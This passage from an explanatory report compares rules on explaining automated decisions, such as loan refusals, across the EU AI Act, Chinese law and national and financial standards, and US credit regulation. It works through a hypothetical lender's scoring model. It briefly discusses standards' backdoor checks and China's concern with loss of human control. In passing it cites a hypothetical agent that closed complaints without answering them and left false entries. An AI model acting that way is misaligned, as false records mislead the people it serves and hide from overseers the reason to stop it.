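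The duty is harder to apply when the lender buys its scores from a credit agency. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer, a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". The agency runs the scoring system, so it is probably the deployer, but the lender takes the decision. Each could say that Article 86 does not apply to it. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice prevented a similar evasion under the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision. It has not ruled on whether the same reasoning applies to the AI Act.

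The penalties for ignoring a request depend largely on national law. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of specific articles, but Article 86 is not one of them. Member states must still provide effective penalties for any breach.

### Whether anyone can use the right yet

The Omnibus changed the dates in Article 113. According to the European Parliament and Council, the original date of August 2026 was unworkable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

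| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, unless it specifies another date |
| 2 December 2027 | Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, for systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

Articles 11 to 14 are in the postponed sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives no separate date for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows the general date as unchanged. People have therefore formally had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026.

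But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in a postponed section. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat Article 6(2) as applying only from 2 December 2027. A lender can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

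An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The legislators amended dozens of provisions and could easily have postponed Article 86 as well. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to check the date of each obligation and not to assume that every date has moved.

The lender would probably win under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every Annex III system in use today predates December 2027, so even an applicant who is right about the list would probably fail. The wording leaves a little doubt because different parts of Chapter III start on different dates,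 but the European Parliament and Council explain the rule as a grace period for systems that predate the high-risk requirements.

The same rule could delay the right far beyond 2027. If the example lender installed its software in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, someone refused a loan in 2032 might still have no claim under Article 86. The rule also covers copies of the same type and model that the provider sells after December 2027. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline. Lenders often refit their models to new data, so the length of the delay depends largely on whether a refit counts as a significant change.

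The Commission's guidance may not settle these questions. The amended Article 96 requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 but does not mention Article 86. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are also preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. Roccia (2026) wrote in *A view from Brussels* in June that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

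Until the dispute is resolved, refused borrowers should rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Rejected job applicants are worse off, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act clearly entitles them to an explanation today if a recruiter really considered their application after the tool had ranked it.

### The European standards

Articles 13 and 14 are too general for an engineer to build from, so the EU is relying on standards to supply the detail. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they had by then published only a quality management standard and were still developing the others.

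The standards are voluntary, but under the Act, a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law before having a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN and CENELEC originally planned one document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but have since split it into three drafts. The transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, is for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service in any sector. According to its summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft will contain requirements and guidance, but the summary does not specify how a provider should explain an output. The logging draft dates from May 2026. The two bodies are also adapting an international standard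 on AI logs, which is due to be published in June 2027 according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025).

More detail is available about the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes the draft's table of contents, which distinguishes reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. The draft addresses how quickly a person must react and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. It also sets functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state.

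The draft goes further than Article 14 in one respect, by covering testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. The lender could test for this by slipping some deliberately wrong scores into the officers' work and counting how many they catch. Another clause, which takes up roughly one of the document's 29 pages, covers support and training for the people who have to interpret outputs. None of the draft's headings mentions checking whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did.

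Public consultation on the oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if this consultation goes well. Comments then have to wait for the next version, so the first could be published with a weakness that a reviewer has already pointed out.

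None of these standards will determine what counts as a "clear and meaningful" explanation under Article 86. The presumption covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III, not the deployer's duty to the people affected. A lender that followed every standard could still lose in court over the explanation it sent to an applicant.

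## China's explanation duties and its national AI standards

One sentence in Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, gives a refused loan applicant the right to an explanation. Regulators get far more information, because companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion must register them with the state, assess their safety and keep logs for inspectors. Several of China's national AI standards support this supervision.

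### The right in Article 24

Article 24 applies when an organisation uses personal information to make automated decisions. The process must be transparent and the results fair, and the organisation may not impose unreasonably different prices or terms on different people. A person can "require the personal information processor to give an explanation" when automated decision-making significantly affects their rights and interests, according to the English text in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. The person can also reject a decision that the organisation made only by automated means.

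The word "only" limits the right to reject a decision, but not the right to an explanation. An applicant could therefore argue that the lender owes an explanation even if a loan officer took part in the refusal. It is uncertain whether the GDPR right applies in that situation. In reply, the lender could cite the law's definition of automated decision-making. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024), the definition covers the use of computer programs to analyse and evaluate a person's behaviour, habits, or economic, health or credit status, and the making of decisions. If the program only produced a score and the officer decided, the lender could say that no automated decision took place.

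The right to reject an automated decision is, as written, broader than its European counterpart, because Article 24 makes no exception for contracts or consent. However, the article does not specify what must happen after someone rejects a decision. If the decision was a loan refusal, a loan officer would presumably have to review the application, and could then refuse it again.

Article 24 also does not specify what an explanation must contain. In *算法透明层次论*, an article on levels of algorithmic transparency, 安 (2023) criticises the provision as too general and abstract to answer some key questions. The provision's wording does not clearly rule out the reply "Your score was 563 and you needed 600", which would probably fail under the GDPR. A Chinese court could reason as the Court of Justice did in Dun & Bradstreet, but it would have little text on which to base that reasoning.

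In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, 刘 and 赵 (2024), of a Shanghai district court, argue that the clause's vagueness has left courts without settled rules for reviewing explanations, and they propose a three-step test. A court would first decide whether the decision had a significant effect on the person. It would then examine whether the content of the explanation was lawful, reasonable and within proper limits, and how much detail the setting called for. Finally, it would apply the ordinary rules of civil liability. In the example applicant's case, the loan refusal would probably pass the first step, and the argument would be about how much detail a lender owes.

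### What happens in court

One Chinese case shows how a court might examine an algorithm's logic without relying on a right to explanation. Xu Xingquan sued Alimama, an Alibaba company, over an internet service, and the result of a big-data analysis mattered to the dispute. Wan and Peng (2024) report in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization* that the court treated the logic behind that result as a fact that needed proof. It would not rely on the expert analysis alone, because that would let technical analysis replace the judge's decision. But it also warned judges against substituting legal judgment for technical judgment.

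If a court took the same view of the example lender's refusal, a report from the lender's own data team would not be enough to prove that its score was right. The lender would have to show how it produced the score. This could be more demanding than sending the applicant a letter, but it helps only applicants who have already sued.

Article 24 also bans unreasonable differences in price. The best-known abuse is using data about regular customers to charge them more than new ones. *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (温 and 朱, 2025) reports that consumers very rarely win such cases. An explanation of how the seller set the price would be useful evidence, but the seller could argue that it owes none because paying a few yuan more is not a significant effect.

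Trade secrecy is another obstacle to explanation. Wan and Peng cite a Shenzhen ruling in a dispute between two companies as a sign that Chinese courts now protect algorithms as trade secrets. When trade secrecy conflicts with the duty to explain, the EU leaves the decision to an authority or a court. Wan and Peng find that Chinese scholars have noticed this conflict but have rarely proposed a workable procedure for resolving it. Wan and Peng suggest relying on local and counterfactual explanations, which disclose less of an algorithm's logic.

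Wang notes that regulators can fine an organisation up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law. For harm caused online, a court can award up to 500,000 yuan when the loss is difficult to determine. But a regulator or court first has to decide that an explanation was inadequate, and the law gives them few criteria for judging this.

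### The algorithm rules and the filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and three other departments issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules apply to online services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches or schedule work. They probably don't cover the example lender's scoring formula, but they would cover an app that ranks loan offers for its users.

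Article 17 of the rules requires a provider whose algorithm significantly affects users' rights and interests to give an explanation and take responsibility. Article 16 requires a more general notice telling all users the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. The loan app could satisfy Article 16 by telling everyone that it ranks offers by interest rate and likelihood of approval, but that would not tell a particular user why the app showed them only expensive loans.

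China's rules mostly recommend explainability rather than require it. Wang describes the rules as requiring providers to disclose how they search, rank, select and push content, but Wan and Peng point out that the rules only "encourage" providers to make these processes more transparent and explainable. An app must publish rules for its service, but it can probably use a ranking model that nobody can fully explain.

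Providers that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file information with the CAC. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, the provider's self-assessment of the algorithm and the text the provider intends to publish. Wang thinks filing gives regulators a basic understanding of the algorithms and helps them decide who is responsible if something goes wrong. Wan and Peng are more critical because, without a uniform standard, providers decide how detailed the public information is.

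| Who receives the information | Source of the duty | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| A person whom an automated decision significantly affects | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An explanation on request, with no specified content |
| A user whom an algorithm significantly affects | Algorithm rules, Article 17 | An explanation, with no specified content |
| All users of a recommendation service | Algorithm rules, Article 16 | The algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms |
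| The regulator | Algorithm rules, filing and inspection | The type of algorithm, a self-assessment, logs, and technical help during inspections |

An individual can ask why an algorithm produced a particular result, but has no specified way to check the answer. The regulator can inspect logs and demand technical help, but the filing describes the algorithm in general and need not explain any particular result. Fines for breaching the algorithm rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, much less than those under the Personal Information Protection Law.

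### Who writes the standards, and whom they bind

The Standardization Administration of China oversees national standards, and technical committees draft them. TC260 is responsible for cybersecurity, which in China includes much of AI safety. TC28 covers information technology and has an AI subcommittee, SC42. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own AI committee, which works on standards for industry.

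Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory. Those with the prefix GB/T are recommended, and a company may ignore them unless a law, a contract or its own public commitment obliges it to comply. TC260 also publishes technical documents, which are neither national standards nor mandatory.

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on what to assess. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, 贾 explains that the document is not mandatory, but gives companies a reference for their assessments and the authorities a reference for judging them. A company that ignored it would therefore risk failing a compulsory assessment. 贾 also gives the difficulty of explaining algorithms as one reason to use such assessments.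 Assessments let regulators examine how a company builds and tests a system even when nobody can trace the cause of a particular harm.

The technical document later became the starting point for a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which supports filing, testing and evaluation. Recommended standards can also come up in court cases. *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases* (Zhou, Meng and Li, 2025) advises judges to find the legal basis for a decision first and then establish how a standard connects to it. A standard on explanations could therefore help a judge apply Article 24, but it could not replace the law.

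### What the standards contain on explainability

China's AI vocabulary, GB/T 41867-2022, *Information technology* (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand, as does the international vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989. The example applicant's Shapley values would fit this definition. But the Chinese vocabulary does not oblige anyone to provide them, and it contains no test of whether they are faithful to the model.

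More detailed requirements have been on the official agenda since June 2024, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the CAC and two other bodies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The guidelines set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. The Chinese text, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), includes technical requirements and test methods for explainability among the planned ethics standards, and places traceability in a separate group with robustness and reliability.

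Other texts could supply some of the detail. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification, describes approaches to explaining AI systems, but it would not bind companies even if China adopted it as a recommended standard. GB/T 42888-2023 covers the security assessment of machine-learning algorithms. China's financial industry has its own standard, JR/T 0221-2021, which lists accepted explanation methods.

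### What GB/T 45654 tests instead

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the English translation of GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what a company has to demonstrate about a chatbot or image generator it offers to the public. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It does not require providers to explain why the model produced a particular output.

Testers instead check the model's answers. The company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable content. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then make another draw of at least 1,000 and check those answers with keywords or software classifiers. The model passes if at least 90% of the answers are free of the listed risks.

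A separate test measures refusals. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive topic.

The standard also bars a company from using a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It requires records that make training data traceable. For data the company collected itself, inspectors check a sample for timestamps and source information. These records could show that a model was trained on a particular website, but not that the website caused a particular answer.

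The company must give users a brief general description of the service that covers its intended uses and limitations, the personal information it collects, and a summary of its models and algorithms. It must also give users a way to complain, but the standard does not require it to answer a complaint with an explanation of the model's output.

Suppose the example lender offers a public chatbot, and the chatbot tells the applicant that the lender refused the loan because of a missed payment. In fact, the applicant had missed no payments, and the lender refused the loan because of a low income. The standard is stricter about financial information services, where it counts unreliable content and gross conflicts with common knowledge as risks. But a missed payment is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan, so a tester who read the answer without the applicant's file would have no reason to reject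 it. To find the error, the tester would have to compare the answer with the lender's records and its scoring formula.

One requirement does concern hidden behaviour. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears in its input. Assessors check that the company has a technical method for detecting backdoors and records of using it. The standard does not prescribe a method, so the value of this check depends heavily on which method the company chooses.

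It is also unclear how strictly the authorities can enforce these measures. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the translation, doubts that they can enforce the more demanding ones when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most ambitious language on explanations appears in a non-binding document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework treats poor explainability as a safety risk because people cannot easily predict, correct or assign responsibility for the outputs of a system they do not understand. It recommends clear explanations of a system's internal structure, reasoning and outputs that accurately reflect how the system reached its results. No developer can yet explain a large language model this completely, and the framework sets no test for how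 close an explanation must come.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025, still lists weak explainability as a risk. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it keeps the structure of the first version but adds guidance for each stage of a system's life and five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

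The new version also gives more attention to loss of human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports a new principle on preventing it. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a new appendix lists the subject first among its principles for trustworthy AI and recommends controls at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

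*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found that Chinese writing has no established definition of loss of control over AI. It distinguishes cases where a system stops following set rules or human wishes from cases where people can no longer manage it. The agent that closed complaints without answering them would be out of control in the first sense, even though the lender could still switch it off.

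Parts of the framework could become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into mandatory standards and regulations much faster than the United States does with NIST's risk management framework. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

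A one-click control would work even if nobody could explain the system, but the operator would still need a reason to use it. False entries like the complaints agent's could hide that reason.

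## China's financial standard and its list of accepted methods

China's most detailed text on explaining AI applies only to finance. On 26 March 2021 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued the *Evaluation specification of artificial intelligence algorithm in financial application* (JR/T 0221-2021). It lists the techniques that count as explaining a complex model and specifies how many of them a bank needs. As in GB/T standards, the "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Companies whose algorithms it covers helped draft it, including China's largest banks, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent Cloud.

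### Requirements, checks and pass criteria

The standard covers security, explainability, accuracy and performance (mostly speed). An algorithm must meet the security requirements before anyone may use it in finance.

Most of the text is tables. Each row gives a requirement, a method of assessing it and a criterion for passing. One row, for example, requires developers to choose a model's inputs without discrimination. The assessor checks this by reading documents, and the model passes if the design document shows no obvious discrimination. For other rows, the assessor inspects the system, interviews staff, reads code, or runs tests and simulated attacks.

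A final column separates uses that involve funds, which generally face more requirements, from those that do not. The standard does not define this distinction. Presumably, approving a loan involves funds and running a chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours does not. A credit agency's score is harder to classify, because the agency moves no money itself but a lender may do so based on the score.

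### Simple models and complex ones

The explainability chapter starts with how developers prepare a model's inputs. The inputs must make business sense and have realistic values, and the system must record their definitions. Where funds are involved, developers may combine inputs only as discrete categories, such as "low income and high debt". They may not construct complicated inputs that have no business meaning.

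The system then explains simple models by their own statistics or rules. For a regression, which fits a formula to past data, it shows the weights and tests of their statistical significance. For a decision tree, it shows the tree. If the example lender had fitted its formula by regression, the weights of 4, −3 and 0.5 would be the main part of the explanation. Uses that involve funds also need overall figures such as the average size of the model's errors, although these measure accuracy and don't show how the model works.

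If a bank uses a deep-learning model or an ensemble, which combines many simpler models, the standard requires it to state why the model is necessary. The standard doesn't define what counts as a good reason, and the bank doesn't have to show that a simpler model performed worse.

These complex models are also exempt from every requirement at the preparation stage. This makes some sense, because a deep network forms its own combinations of inputs and nobody can check each one for business meaning. But the exemption also covers recording what the inputs are and choosing them without discrimination, which a bank could do for any model. Instead, complex models have to satisfy two lists of explanation methods.

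### The nine accepted methods

For uses that involve funds, a bank needs any three methods from the first list and any two from the second. For other uses, one from each is enough.

| List | Method | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Partial dependence | The average output when one input is set to the same value for everyone, repeated for different values |
| First | Individual conditional expectation | How the output for one case changes as one input changes |
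| First | Accumulated local effects | The average effect of small changes in an input, measured on cases that already have similar values and then added up |
| First | Global surrogate | A simple model that imitates the complex one across all cases |
| First | Local surrogate | A simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the one in question |
| First | Shapley values | Each input's average contribution to one output |
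| Second | Counterfactual explanation | Whether changing an input would change the result |
| Second | Prototypes and criticisms | Typical cases, and cases that the typical ones represent badly |
| Second | Influential instances | The training examples that most affected the model or a prediction |

Accumulated local effects avoid the unrealistic cases that partial dependence can involve. To find the average score at an income of 200, partial dependence gives that income to every applicant, including people whose other details make it very unlikely.

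The standard has an unusual test for counterfactuals, in which the tester negates an input and checks whether the result is always negated too. This could work for a yes-or-no input such as "has missed a payment", but not for a number such as an income of 30, which has no opposite. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of counterfactual, which tells a person what change would have been enough to change the result.

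### Two methods and the example applicant

A regression doesn't have to satisfy the two lists, so suppose the lender has replaced its formula with an ensemble. The ensemble has learned the earlier variation, with its 30-point penalty for applicants who earn less than 35 and owe more than 15. The example applicant again scores 533.

For individual conditional expectation, the lender changes this applicant's income but keeps the debt at 20 and the time at the address at 6 months. For partial dependence, it gives every applicant the same income, averages their scores, and repeats this at other incomes. If one applicant in ten owes more than 15, the results are as follows.

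| Income set to | The example applicant's score | Average score of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 533 | 605 |
| 34 | 549 | 621 |
| 35 | 583 | 628 |
| 40 | 603 | 648 |

The applicant's score jumps by 34 points between incomes of 34 and 35, and 30 of those points come from the penalty no longer applying. The average score rises by only 7 points because the penalty affects a tenth of applicants. A manager who saw only the average could easily miss the rule. The standard accepts both methods, and the bank chooses which to use.

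A global surrogate could leave the penalty out altogether. Suppose the lender uses its original formula as the surrogate. The standard suggests measuring the similarity of the two models with R², which here is the share of the variation in the ensemble's scores that the surrogate reproduces. If 5% of applicants incur the penalty and the ensemble's scores have a standard deviation of 50, then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{0.05\times 30^2}{50^2}=0.982$$

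The surrogate gives the example applicant 563 instead of 533 and gets some decisions wrong, despite what looks like an excellent match. Someone who earns 34, owes 16 and has spent 44 months at the same address scores 580 under the ensemble and is refused, but the surrogate gives the same person 610, which is a pass.

The standard sets no minimum R², so a much worse surrogate could also qualify. Its only firm requirement for the surrogate is that it be interpretable.

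### What the assessor does not check

The assessor has to test the algorithm for only one of the nine methods, counterfactual explanation. For the other eight, the assessor only inspects the system. An inspection can establish, for example, that the bank has software for calculating Shapley values, but not that the values accurately reflect the model.

The standard is much stricter about accuracy than about the quality of explanations, for which it sets no numerical threshold. If its use involves funds, a model that predicts whether borrowers will default must rank a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter in at least 75% of pairs. A single real-time prediction must take no more than ten minutes.

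The methods also don't have to agree. *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究* (张, 岳 and colleagues, 2026), a review of explainability risks in digital finance, cites a study that compared two popular tools on credit-risk models: SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which builds local surrogates. For the same refused loan, SHAP gave the debt-to-income ratio as the main reason, while LIME put more weight on the age of the business. A bank could count both tools towards its three methods without finding out which was right.

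A bank can even pass without being able to explain an individual refusal. It could choose partial dependence, accumulated local effects and a global surrogate from the first list, and prototypes and influential instances from the second, which is one of 60 possible combinations of three methods and two. The first three describe the model's behaviour across all cases, prototypes describe the data, and the influential instances may be those that shaped the model as a whole.

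The standard's record-keeping rules would be more useful to someone who doubted an explanation. Banks must record where their training data came from, and keep the scripts that built the model, its parameters and its old versions. With these, an auditor could rerun the version that refused the example applicant, raise the income from 34 to 35, and find the penalty. But the standard contains no instruction for the assessor to do this.

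### What the customer receives

The standard entitles customers to a warning about the algorithm's inherent defects and risks, but not to reasons for a decision. An applicant who wants reasons has to rely on Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, and the standard has no guidance on how a bank should turn a partial dependence graph into an answer.

One of the security requirements may discourage detailed explanations. To prevent outsiders from reconstructing a model, a bank must limit the information its system returns to the minimum that meets users' needs. The concern is reasonable, because someone can work out a simple formula from a few applicants' data and exact scores. A customer could argue that "users' needs" include an explanation, but the bank could cite the same rule to justify a short one.

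A trade association's draft standard is more generous to applicants. The Guangxi E-Commerce Enterprise Federation's *Ethical and Security Evaluation Norms* (2026) would have lenders give refused applicants clear, personalised main reasons. Lenders would also build a set of test cases, in which at least 90% of explanations would have to be reasonable and consistent. However, the standard is voluntary, was still a working draft in January 2026, and does not define a reasonable explanation.

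### Objectives, backdoors and monitoring

Some of the standard's other checks concern what a model is built to do and whether it behaves as expected.

The first table in the security chapter covers the objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise. The design document must describe this function, which must not discriminate by skin colour, sex, nationality, age or health. The system also must not replace it with a substitute that takes less computation. That rule appears under computing costs, but it could also apply to a lender that documented one objective and trained its model on an easier one. These checks cover the documented objective, but a model can learn to optimise for something else. The agent that closed complaints without answering them might well have had a documented and unbiased objective.

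A bank needs only one of two defences against backdoors. It can filter out inputs that might trigger a backdoor or, for deep learning, have the ability to prune the model, which means removing some of its artificial neurons in the hope of removing the backdoor too. The assessor checks for the filter or for a plan that mentions pruning. The standard requires simulated attacks of other kinds, but it doesn't require anyone to test the defence by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model.

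Once a model is in use, the bank must monitor its running state, unusual events, changes in its inputs and the distribution of its predictions. This monitoring should detect a sudden doubling of refusals. It might miss a model that has refused people for a bad reason since its first day, because there would be no sudden change to detect.

### The 2026 guidance on AI in banks

The standard still appears to be in force, and the Guangxi draft lists it as a reference. It predates banks' wide use of large language models. The two lists apply to these models because they are deep-learning models, but some of the methods suit them poorly. For example, there is no obvious way to draw a partial dependence graph for a letter of application. A local surrogate is more practical, because the bank can delete words from the letter and see how the model's answer changes.

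The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which supervises banks and insurers, issued newer guidance on 18 June, the *关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见* (2026). The NFRA tells institutions to develop methods of explaining their models and to set their own explainability standards for high-risk uses. A technology that is not explainable enough may only assist in such uses, and a person must make the final decision.

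The guidance does not define "explainable enough" or mention JR/T 0221-2021. A bank could argue that a model with five accepted methods must be explainable enough, but a supervisor who knew how little those methods prove might disagree. The definition of a high-risk model is also unclear. It includes credit approval, but its wording may cover only generative AI, which would exclude the example lender's ensemble.

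Regardless of that definition, a person must review any key decision that AI contributes to if it affects customers' rights or has a material financial effect. The institution must keep the original data, the "reasoning path" and a record of any thresholds triggered. For the example applicant's refusal, that record would show the score of 533 and the pass mark of 600. For a language model, a bank might keep the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

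陈 (2026) argues in a June column, *全球金融大模型应用、存在问题及对中国的借鉴*, that large models can only play a supporting role in core financial decisions because nobody can fully trace how they reach a result. 陈 also reports that automation bias is common among front-line staff, which weakens human review.

Banks and insurers that use generative AI for high-risk purposes or to serve the public must also report this to the regulator. According to the guidance, the NFRA plans to develop a technical framework for generative AI with other government departments. This framework could define what counts as enough explanation. Lin (2026) recommends a similar progression in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector*, from broad principles through pilot programmes and handbooks to binding rules.

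### Whether banks follow the standard

There is little public evidence of how banks apply JR/T 0221-2021. In its published list of standards, one bank marks it as met but does not identify its explanation methods or who assessed them. 张, 岳 and colleagues describe explanation tools at several Chinese banks, including a system at WeBank that shows how much each input contributed to a money-laundering alert. However, their sources for these examples are articles on software companies' websites, which don't show whether the explanations are accurate.

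The same review calls for unified technical standards on explainability but never mentions JR/T 0221-2021, which was published five years earlier. This is only one article, but the omission suggests that the standard is probably not central to how Chinese banks explain their models. Article 51 of the 2024 data security measures for banks and insurers, which the review does cite, separately requires banks to examine whether a model is explainable before they start using it.

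## US financial regulators: reasons for the applicant, validation for the bank

US lenders must by law give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, whatever kind of model they use. A bank's own reviewers and its supervisors also want evidence that the model is sound. Those expectations come from guidance, which federal regulators rewrote in April 2026 and which does not cover generative AI.

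### What the notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to receive them.

The reasons must be specific. According to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. "Your score was 563 and you needed 600" would therefore be an inadequate explanation in the United States, and probably in the EU.

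The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car.

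However, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The example applicant's notice could list only "income, debt, length of residence", so the applicant would not learn that 6 months was too short, or that an income of 39.25 would have been enough. In the EU, this notice would probably fail the Court of Justice's test in Dun & Bradstreet.

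In another respect the US rule is stronger. The GDPR right is certain only for solely automated decisions, but a US lender owes reasons whether a model or a person refused the loan. The commentary also covers mixtures of the two:

| How the lender reached the refusal | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the scoring stage | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the scoring stage, but a loan officer then refused | The factors that the officer reviewed |
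| The score was neither a pass nor a fail, and an officer decided | Both |
| A rule required automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

A US lender therefore gains nothing by having an employee sign each refusal.

### Choosing the principal reasons

Regulation B doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It describes two ways for lenders with a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

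Suppose that, on average, the people who barely pass the example lender's test earn 33, owe 14 and have spent 24 months at their address, which gives a score of 602.

| Factor | Example applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 160 | 40 | 132 | 12 |
| Debt | −60 | −30 | 30 | −42 | 18 |
| Time at address | 3 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 |

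Compared with all applicants, this applicant's main problem is low income. The shortfalls are the same size as the applicant's Shapley values, because the formula is linear and both calculations start from the same average. Compared with people who barely passed, the main problem is debt, because those people earn only slightly more than this applicant but owe much less.

The commentary permits either answer. The choice hardly matters here, because the lender can list all three factors. But a lender using a model with hundreds of inputs still gives only about four reasons, and the comparison group may determine which four the applicant sees. An applicant who wants to pass next time would probably learn more from a comparison with people who barely passed.

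Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method. The commentary doesn't specify how similar the results must be, and the two official methods can produce different results.

Both official methods assume that each factor has its own points. In the earlier variation, the 30-point penalty for combining a low income with a high debt belongs to neither factor alone. The Shapley value splits it equally. A lender could instead assign all 30 points to debt, which would make debt the main reason even in the comparison with all applicants. The commentary gives no guidance on how to divide such a penalty, although complex models are good at finding such combinations.

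### The credit score behind the decision

Many lenders rely partly on a score from a credit bureau. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires these lenders to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

These factors explain the score, but under the commentary the lender must still give its own reasons for refusing the loan. An applicant might learn that high card balances lowered the bureau's score, and that the lender refused the loan because the applicant had only lived at the current address for a short time. It is also not enough for the lender to disclose that it used a credit report. If it refused the loan because of overdue debts in that report, it must give those debts as the reason.

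In the EU, the person could demand an explanation from the agency only after the Court of Justice treated the score as a decision in its own right. In the United States, the lender supplies both sets of factors.

### The withdrawn circulars

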